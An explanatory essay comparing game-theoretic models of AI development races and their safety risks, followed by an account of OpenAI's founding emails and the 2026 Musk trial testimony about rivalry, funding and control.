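| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
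|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Putting numbers into these formulas for two teams gives the following risks.

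| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| µ = 1, e = 1/2 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

In every row the teams are safest when they know nothing. In the first row, a team that doesn't know its capability chooses a safety level of 1/2. A team that knows its capability c chooses c/2, so the strongest possible team also chooses 1/2 and every weaker team chooses less. A weak team has little to lose by being less safe, because the extra risk matters only if it wins, which it rarely does. Strong teams don't make up for this, because they already use part of their advantage to be safer than weak teams. That brings the scores closer together, and the closer the scores are, the more any further caution reduces a strong team's chance of winning.

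With public information, the danger comes from close races. To overtake a leader that is Δ ahead and has safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e before its rival has a reason to overtake it. Between bitter rivals (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. When µ is 1, the average gap between two such teams is 1/3, so the average risk is 2/3.

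Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on µ and e. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be even weaker. This becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, the top two teams only need to be close for the winner to be dangerous. But when enmity is low, as in the last row, a team that can see it is behind has less reason to fight for the lead, so public information can be safer.

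Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggested that teams might share more about their abilities when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep them secret otherwise. They warned, however, that secrecy could prevent the trust an agreement would need. A laboratory that learns how capable its systems are may also learn that they are dangerous and take more care. The model leaves out this benefit of knowledge, because its teams learn nothing about danger from their capability.

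### Another laboratory joins the race

The 2013 paper compares races with different numbers of teams but doesn't model what happens when a new laboratory joins one. The figures from here to the end of the next subsection are calculations from its model, not findings of the paper.

When two teams have the maximum enmity of 1, know nothing about their capabilities, and µ = 1, the risk is 1/2. If a third team joins and enmity stays at 1, the risk rises to 2/3. If its arrival halves everyone's enmity, the risk falls to 1/3. The risk stays the same if enmity falls to 2/3, since 2/3 times three teams equals 1 times two. A new laboratory therefore makes the race safer only if enmity multiplied by the number of teams falls.

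This is hardest when there are few teams. A third team has to reduce enmity by more than a third, while an eleventh has to reduce it by only a little over 9 percent.

A non-profit could plausibly reduce enmity by promising to share the benefits of AGI, which would make its victory less threatening to everyone else. But its promise wouldn't change how the existing teams feel about each other, and the formula requires enmity to fall between all teams. A laboratory could increase enmity if it joins because its founders distrust the leading team, as OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind.

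The argument for entering changes if there is only one team to begin with. A lone team wins whatever it does, so in the model it has no reason to cut corners, and the risk is zero. If a rival joins, with µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises to 1/2. Yet if we give an outsider the same payoff as a losing team, the newcomer gains by joining. Its expected payoff rises from 0 to 1/4, while the first team's falls from 1 to 1/4. If enmity is 1/2 or less, both teams take full precautions and the newcomer adds no risk.

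So a laboratory can have a good reason of its own to enter a race even though entering makes a disaster much more likely. This calculation assumes that a lone developer would be perfectly safe, which is its weak point. Someone who believes that the first team is careless, and would be careless even without competition, can consistently argue that a second laboratory would help. The 2013 model can't represent that belief, because its teams neglect safety only to improve their chances of winning.

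Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk when each team knows its own capability. With e = 1/2 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The effect is small and appears only when capability matters much more than precautions.

### The careful laboratory's choice

A founder might accept that a new laboratory adds to the competition but expect to offset this by being more careful than the others. Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and the rival keeps its safety level at 0.5 whatever the new laboratory does. If the new laboratory also chooses 0.5, it wins half the time and the total risk is 0.5.

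If it takes full precautions instead, it wins only when its capability exceeds the rival's by more than 0.5, which has a probability of 1/8. The risk is zero if the new laboratory wins and 0.5 in the other seven-eighths of cases, so the total risk falls to 0.4375. Full caution reduces the risk by only an eighth because the careful laboratory usually loses.

The laboratory gains from full caution only if e, which measures how much it minds losing, is below 1/3. With e = 1, only its own success counts, and full caution halves its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.125. With e = 0, it cares only about avoiding a disaster, and full caution raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.5625. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI before it did, as a laboratory with e near 0 would.

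Even a laboratory with no enmity shouldn't take full precautions in this model. If it chooses a safety level of 5/6, it wins 2/9 of the time and the total risk falls to about 0.426, slightly lower than with full caution. A careful laboratory improves safety only by winning, so it does best to give up a little care for a better chance of winning. This is the strongest argument in the model for having a safety-minded laboratory at the frontier, but such a laboratory could also use it to justify taking fewer precautions than it should.

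The result changes if the rival can respond. Suppose the new laboratory commits to full precautions before the rival chooses, and the rival has an enmity of 1. The rival no longer needs to take such large risks to win, so its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82 instead of 0.5. The new laboratory now wins a third of the time, and the total risk falls to about 0.12. Even if the new laboratory's enmity is also 1, its expected payoff is 0.33, more than the 0.25 it would get in an ordinary race.

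But the new laboratory would have to keep its promise after the rival became more careful. At that point, the laboratory could raise its expected payoff to about 0.43 by lowering its own safety to about 0.7. A rival that expected this would have no reason to be more careful. A promise of caution therefore works best if the laboratory can't easily withdraw it and rivals can check that the laboratory is keeping it.

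### How much the better team's advantage counts

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their model has two states. A higher score only makes a state more likely to win, and a parameter they call decisiveness determines how much more likely. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 98 percent if it is 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, their model approaches the 2013 one.

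Luck generally makes the race safer, because there is less point in cutting corners if the extra speed may not help. It also reverses part of the information result. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6.

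They explain this by two effects of seeing a rival's capability. Two states may find that they are close and cut corners to win, or find that they are far apart and compete less. When luck plays a large part, close rivals have less to gain from taking risks, so the second effect is stronger. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

Their example of a race that became more decisive is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that spending money would produce a bomb, and secrecy and haste increased. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing each laboratory's progress would help early on but could be dangerous near the end.

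Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate private information. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and American officials believed they were behind. The United States built 40 missiles by 1961 and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly disclosing its capabilities. They chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't count as a test of it. They acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, which makes it difficult to say whether today's laboratories should disclose more or less.

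In the 2013 model, the loser's precautions have no effect on the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also consider races in which both sides test dangerous technology, so the loser's safety counts for up to half of the total. Rivals then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, but a careful laboratory can reduce the danger without winning. In the earlier example with a fixed rival, full caution would lower the risk from 0.5 to 0.25 if both sides' safety counted equally, but only to 0.4375 if just the winner's counted. These figures are again a calculation, not a result from either paper.

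### When speed benefits everyone

In the 2013 model, the teams gain nothing as a group from getting AI sooner, so cutting corners on safety can change who wins but otherwise only adds danger. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, dropped the assumption that getting AI sooner has no collective benefit and reached a different conclusion about regulation.

In one model of an AI race, two developers work through many rounds, earning a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. A developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is faster but risks a setback that destroys the developer's gains. Some developers always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Developers imitate successful strategies, which therefore spread through the population.

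When the final prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, the results depend on how many times faster unsafe work is (v) and the probability that a developer who always works unsafely suffers a setback (p). (Han and colleagues write s for speed, but s stands for safety here.) If both developers work unsafely, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − p. Both would do better by working safely if v(1 − p) is below 1, or equivalently if p is above 1 − 1/v.

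An unsafe developer facing a safe one does better than this because it takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe strategies spread only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, both developers are better off taking risks. Above 0.78, they choose safety without a regulator. Between the two, they would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway. A safety rule therefore makes them better off only in this range.

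With more teams, the middle range grows and safety no longer spreads without help, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. This agrees with the 2013 result that larger races tend to be more dangerous. But when the prize is far off, the developers' income in each round matters more, and most of them choose safety. If the risk of a setback is also low, Han and colleagues think governments should sometimes encourage more risk-taking.

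The disagreement with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman comes largely from what each model counts as a disaster. In Han and colleagues' basic version, a setback ruins only the developer who caused it, rather than everyone. They found that sharing the damage among the developers did not change their conclusions about a short race, but their measure of welfare includes only the developers. If an accident could also kill members of the public, a 33 percent risk would be much too high for a government to tolerate for the sake of faster progress.

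### A prize that nobody should want

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. They found that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

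They also identified a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative but firms keep racing. They do so because a firm that left the race would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused. As Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The 2013 model can't produce this result, because it has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds AI.

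In this model, a firm wants everyone to slow down but gains nothing by dropping out alone. This offers an explanation for why some heads of AI companies warn that AI could be catastrophic and ask governments to regulate it while investing billions of dollars in building it. All three can serve a firm's interests at once, even though the combination can look like hypocrisy. The model doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, since a company could also ask for regulation to keep out competitors.

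In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, the risk falls as capability becomes more important. In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, the effect of making developers stronger depends on how many there are. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, the extra resources can also increase safety, but in a crowded market they make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting firms' access to compute could therefore make AI more dangerous if only a few firms were competing.

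Their model is also more favourable to a careful newcomer. A government project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly by leading private firms to be more cautious. A private firm can have a similar effect if it credibly commits to moving slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. This matches the calculation above, in which the rival responded to a promise of full caution. But a non-profit that depends on donors or investors may be unable to go slowly for years, whereas a public laboratory may manage it because it has no need to sell anything.

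### What the models leave out

#### Unequal teams

The 2013 model assumes that every team has the same range of possible capabilities and the same enmity, which doesn't fit a new non-profit facing a company as rich as Google. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states competing over dangerous technologies, covers unequal rivals. In its model, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if that state is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. This suggests that a weak newcomer may do less harm than the formula for identical teams predicts, at least until it has nearly caught up.

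The leader can also offer the laggard something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* models an agreement in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such an agreement can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides lose by breaking it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is of certain sizes.

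#### Repeated play

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real laboratories release one model after another and can change course when a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

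The result depends on how the risk from racing compares with the profit from it. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the risk is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)a, they can slow to the pace of safety research, and a race at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. The second threshold is higher because it applies to a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. That firm gives up growth at rate a and still loses profits to its rival's progress. If both firms slow down together, each gives up only a − b, because its rival's progress also takes less of its profits.

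When the risk is between the two thresholds, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Two identical firms could end up in either one, depending on what each expects the other to do. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds and so makes restraint easier to sustain.

Repeated play also gives a reason to prefer more information. A firm can hold back because it expects its rival to start racing if it does so first. Fudenberg and Koh find that long delays in seeing a rival's progress can make this restraint impossible to sustain, because one firm can build a lead before the other notices. In the 2013 model, a team that sees a close rival can only respond by cutting corners, whereas in repeated play it can reward the rival for going slowly. Whether laboratories should disclose their progress therefore depends on whether they can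 respond to each other before one of them reaches AGI.

#### Spillovers

Laboratories learn from each other's published research, hire each other's staff and copy each other's products. In the 2013 model, public information means only that teams know how capable their rivals are, and it doesn't make any team more capable.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No laboratory could get ahead, so hurrying would not improve its chance at the prize. Each laboratory's research would also add to a danger they all shared, and each would have to take the whole of that danger into account. In the model, the laboratories slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

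This result requires every laboratory to publish everything at once, so it may not support OpenAI's original plan to publish its own research. If only one laboratory published, it would help its rivals without reducing their reasons to race. Gan notes that delays and private research would bring the race back, and that foreign competitors could use whatever the laboratories published.

#### Regulation

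Gan also compares a race between three laboratories with a rule that sets the same pace for all of them. Racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the figures show how large the gap could be if the assumptions were right, and are not forecasts.

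In this example, the industry as a whole would accept another month of delay if it reduced the total hazard by 0.25 percent, enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of 8.3 percent. About 0.5 percentage points of the difference arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because it could lose the prize by waiting a month. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so the 7.5 points are the value needed to produce that speed, not a measurement of how much companies want to win.

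In Gan's model, a single laboratory that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Small acts of restraint may even make its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving laboratory would keep. Gan is therefore less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn about what one careful firm can do.

Requiring more safety work also reduces the risk only partly. If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The laboratories would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute by diverting compute from their customers. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American technology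 companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The Accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

Governments could instead make companies pay for the danger they create. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) calculates how much liability would make waiting more profitable for a company than racing. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and courts couldn't collect damages if the disaster destroyed them too. Liability would have to take effect before a disaster, for example through compulsory insurance or penalties for dangerous conduct that happened to cause no harm.

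## Private letters and court exhibits from OpenAI's first years

In a formal model, the modeller picks a number for how much a team fears a rival's victory. The private letters of OpenAI's founders give some idea of how strong that fear was in one real laboratory and which decisions it affected. Most of these letters are emails and text messages that became public after Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Several of the people who wrote them testified about those years at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

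Musk and OpenAI chose which documents to release. Musk wanted to show that OpenAI's leaders had promised him a charity, while OpenAI wanted to show that he had favoured a for-profit company himself. Neither side's case depended on whether the founders had feared Google, so these choices have probably distorted the evidence about money and control more than that about rivals. Redactions also hide names and whole paragraphs, and several exchanges break off because the writers agreed to talk instead.

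### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could attract many of the field's 50 or so best people. The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages from the court file.

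Altman's argument has two premises, that nobody can prevent AI and that it matters who builds it first. He didn't explain what was wrong with Google or mention the cost of computing. He wrote the email before the laboratory had any staff, money or legal form, so the belief came before the decision. But he was writing to a billionaire whose support he wanted, so we can't tell from the email how strongly he held the belief.

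A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. He proposed that five people govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to everything. So the founders did not object to one organisation reaching AGI first, as long as it was theirs and shared the results.

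Musk explained his objection to Google when he testified in 2026. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit. He told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also claimed to have explained his fears to President Obama in 2015.

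In terms of the 2013 race model, Musk was describing an enmity close to 1, since he thought success by Page's company might be as bad as a disaster. He told the story as a plaintiff who needed the jury to see him as a deceived donor. His 2016 emails are better evidence because he wrote them long before the lawsuit.

### A billion dollars, at least on paper

In November 2015 Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a "neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. He added that this was probably also the best way to become a leading research institution, so the founders were offering researchers an alternative to the race partly to help OpenAI compete in it.

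Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He told them to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. He based that figure on rivals' spending, without working out what the laboratory would need. OpenAI says the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was much closer to the original plan than to the announced $1 billion.

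The founders also discussed the legal form that November. Altman planned a non-profit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) presents this as proof that he questioned the non-profit from the start, and it does show that he had no fixed objection to a company. But his stated concern was researchers' incentives, not raising capital. He thought the plan to pay them a non-profit salary along with shares in Y Combinator would confuse those incentives.

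### DeepMind's expected counteroffers

On 11 December 2015, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. He wrote that people from DeepMind were cornering researchers at the field's main conference, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

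In a February 2016 email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had first offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000. The day after the launch, it raised the salary to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The team also received shares in Y Combinator.

The offers expected from DeepMind led to a decision within a day, and Altman named DeepMind as the reason. The emails don't show whether DeepMind ever made the offers. A bidding war also doesn't prove that the bidders were racing to AGI, since companies compete for scarce staff in every industry. The one DeepMind offer that Brockman listed, $250,000 a year in total, was lower than OpenAI's new salary. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding team far more, about $1.25 million a year, and Google was paying a researcher whom Brockman hoped to hire $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Anyone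 who turned down sums like these to join OpenAI probably believed in the mission or expected the move to pay off later.

Musk told Brockman to raise the offers further. Without the best people in the world, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email is some of the best evidence that a founder sincerely feared a rival. Musk had little to gain by exaggerating, because he was a donor agreeing to pay more and was writing privately to someone who already worked for the project.

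He may still have been wrong about DeepMind. In another email that month, he put the chance that it would build a "deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10 percent, though perhaps not more than 50, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This rule is dangerous if rivals respond to each other by taking less care, though it may suit a car company. Two laboratories that followed it could each believe they were behind, much as American officials believed in the missile gap.

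Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the laboratory's leading scientist, answered more calmly. He told Musk that nobody could build AGI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that powerful ideas come from top people. He said large computer clusters were worth having but played "a less important role". If he was right, OpenAI could catch up with Google by hiring well.

According to longform.social, a digest of the trial coverage, Musk conceded in a 2016 email to a colleague at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because DeepMind was "moving very fast". If the digest is accurate, he connected OpenAI's legal form to a rival's speed before OpenAI's leaders began to argue that compute required changing that form.

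### Sutskever's case for more compute

OpenAI's computing was still cheap in September 2016, when Microsoft offered it cloud computing listed at $60 million for only $10 million over three years, on condition that OpenAI help promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. According to Dawn, he testified in 2026 that OpenAI had depended on his connections for its computing power because he was the only one whose calls Microsoft's chief executive would answer.

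By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about compute. In an email of 12 June he explained that a laboratory with many machines used to be able to run many experiments at once but couldn't run any single one much faster, so a university could compete with Google. New methods now let hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems) work on one experiment, which could be 100 times bigger than before and take a similar time. He attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and said the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

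In an email of 12 July headed "The business of building AGI", Sutskever argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of their ideas before they see the result, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. A laboratory's discoveries therefore depend on how much computing it can do in about a week. Sutskever expected hardware for AI to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought that within as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing to produce AGI if researchers had the right algorithm, which would take two to four more years to find.

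He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he believed that OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also estimated what the rivals had:

| Laboratory | GPUs, by Sutskever's estimate in July 2017 |
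|---|---|
| Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory | About 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for its Go program |
| OpenAI | 600, with 5,000 requested |

Most of this argument would hold even if OpenAI had no competitors. An experiment that needs 5,000 GPUs needs them whether or not Google owns 100,000. But Sutskever also wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that one new chip might put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google, and that exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up, would put it "far ahead of the competition". An exclusive contract may secure a supply of chips, but its main benefit is that rivals have to do without them, which matters most to a laboratory in a race.

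According to a timeline OpenAI published in 2024, the organisation realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for compute. But the purchase Sutskever proposed that July would have cost at most $18 million in the first year, which donors could have paid. OpenAI's leaders were looking for a new structure to meet costs they expected in later years.

### The China exchange of July 2017

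The day after Sutskever's email, Brockman met Musk and sent an account of the meeting to Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and the laboratory. They had talked a little about merging with Cerebras and then, separately, about OpenAI's structure. Musk thought that a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which Brockman didn't list.

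On 21 July Musk forwarded them a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and set out three stages. OpenAI would remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and eventually become a government project, for which he wrote only "when: ??" as the date. The rest of his reply is redacted. Musk proposed talking at the weekend.

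The three men had agreed eight days before this exchange that the non-profit might have to go, so fear over the news from China did not start OpenAI's turn towards profit. Musk's word "another" also implies that he already had reasons. The news may have strengthened their resolve or given them an argument to use with other people.

Musk also worried about theft, rather than about a Chinese laboratory overtaking OpenAI. A richer OpenAI would be a more attractive target, and becoming a company wouldn't by itself make its research harder to steal. A government project might protect the research better, which could be why Brockman included one. He may equally have been thinking of public money, or expected that no government would leave AGI to a private company.

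OpenAI's own success finally started the negotiations. On 11 August, its program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. "This is the triggering event," Musk wrote that night. Sutskever had predicted in July that the laboratory's need for funding would grow along with its results, and a public victory was a good moment to approach investors.

### The quarrel over control

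The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. According to notes Zilis sent Musk on 28 August, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset because the data centre alone would cost that much. Their one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found the notes very annoying and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

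Zilis told Brockman a week later that Musk seemed unwilling to accept less than 50 to 60 percent of the shares. In an email of 13 September Musk proposed to appoint four directors to a board that might grow to 16, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI published the whole email beneath a commentary that quoted this sentence only as far as the word "company". On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, acting on his instructions, set up a new public benefit corporation.

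On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had shown them how important control was to him. They thought that threatening to resign would no longer restrain him once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual in it. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this fear, and so thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

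They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, and said they didn't understand why he cared so much about the CEO title. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier.

Musk answered nine minutes later that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. OpenAI's version gives his reply the same timestamp as Musk's, but the court copy in Internal Tech Emails dates it to the next morning. By 22 September Brockman and Sutskever had also agreed to keep the non-profit. They thought donors might give hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was sure only of tens of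 millions.

This refusal is one of the riskiest decisions in the letters. Sutskever and Brockman believed that OpenAI would soon need a great deal of capital, and they wrote that joining forces with Musk offered the greatest chance of success. If they had cared only about beating Google, they should have accepted his terms. They risked losing their largest donor because they thought that whoever controlled the company might one day control AGI, and perhaps the world. Their choice is therefore strong evidence that they believed the winner of the race would gain decisive power, but it also shows that there were terms they would not accept in order to win.

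A less generous reading is that they wanted power for themselves. Brockman had hoped for equal shares, and the other founders would all have had less say under Musk. Sutskever and Brockman did offer to give up their shares and personal control if that would allow them to work with him, but they would have lost neither unless the offer was accepted.

The founders had started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with AGI. Two years later, some of them didn't trust Musk with it either and had doubts about Altman. People who believe AGI will give its owner enormous power have reason to distrust almost anyone who might build it, including their own partners, so the belief can divide a laboratory as easily as unite it against a rival.

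#### What the witnesses said about 2017

Brockman gave the jury a different explanation of Musk's demands. Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'* reports that Musk had said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. If the money was for Mars, his demand for a majority of the shares had little to do with Google or the cost of compute. Brockman also testified that Musk wanted full control and would decide for himself when to give it up. At a meeting about how to divide the shares, Musk said "I decline", picked up a painting that Sutskever had given him and walked out. AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth* reports another motive from Brockman's testimony, that Musk had disliked lacking control at Zip2, one of his earlier companies.

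Musk testified that he would have accepted a minor profit-making arm, provided that "the tail didn't wag the dog" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI published notes of a call that partly support his account. According to the notes, he agreed that a new company with a social purpose sounded like the right move but said the non-profit should continue in some form. He and Brockman therefore agree that he was willing to consider a company but disagree about how large it would have been and who would have run it.

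Both witnesses had a great deal at stake. Brockman holds shares in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026), and Musk owned a competing AI company. Where the 2017 emails conflict with either man's testimony, the emails are more reliable.

### "Certain failure relative to Google"

After the negotiations collapsed, OpenAI's leaders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital currency to the public. Members of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI says he proposed making the laboratory part of Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars and rapid growth afterward. OpenAI turned him down because its staff didn't want to work at Tesla.

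On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had submitted 83, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would be irrelevant.

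The chart was weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Karpathy had warned Musk that it was an imperfect measure, because some companies care less about publishing, and Brockman pointed out that OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers.

Karpathy made a better argument late that night. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and he guessed it might now be spending half a billion a year. Google's parent company could easily afford this from a profit of about $20 billion. He suspected that compute would be necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. He didn't think OpenAI's funding could ever reach the scale needed to compete. If OpenAI published its research without being able to keep up, it might even help Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

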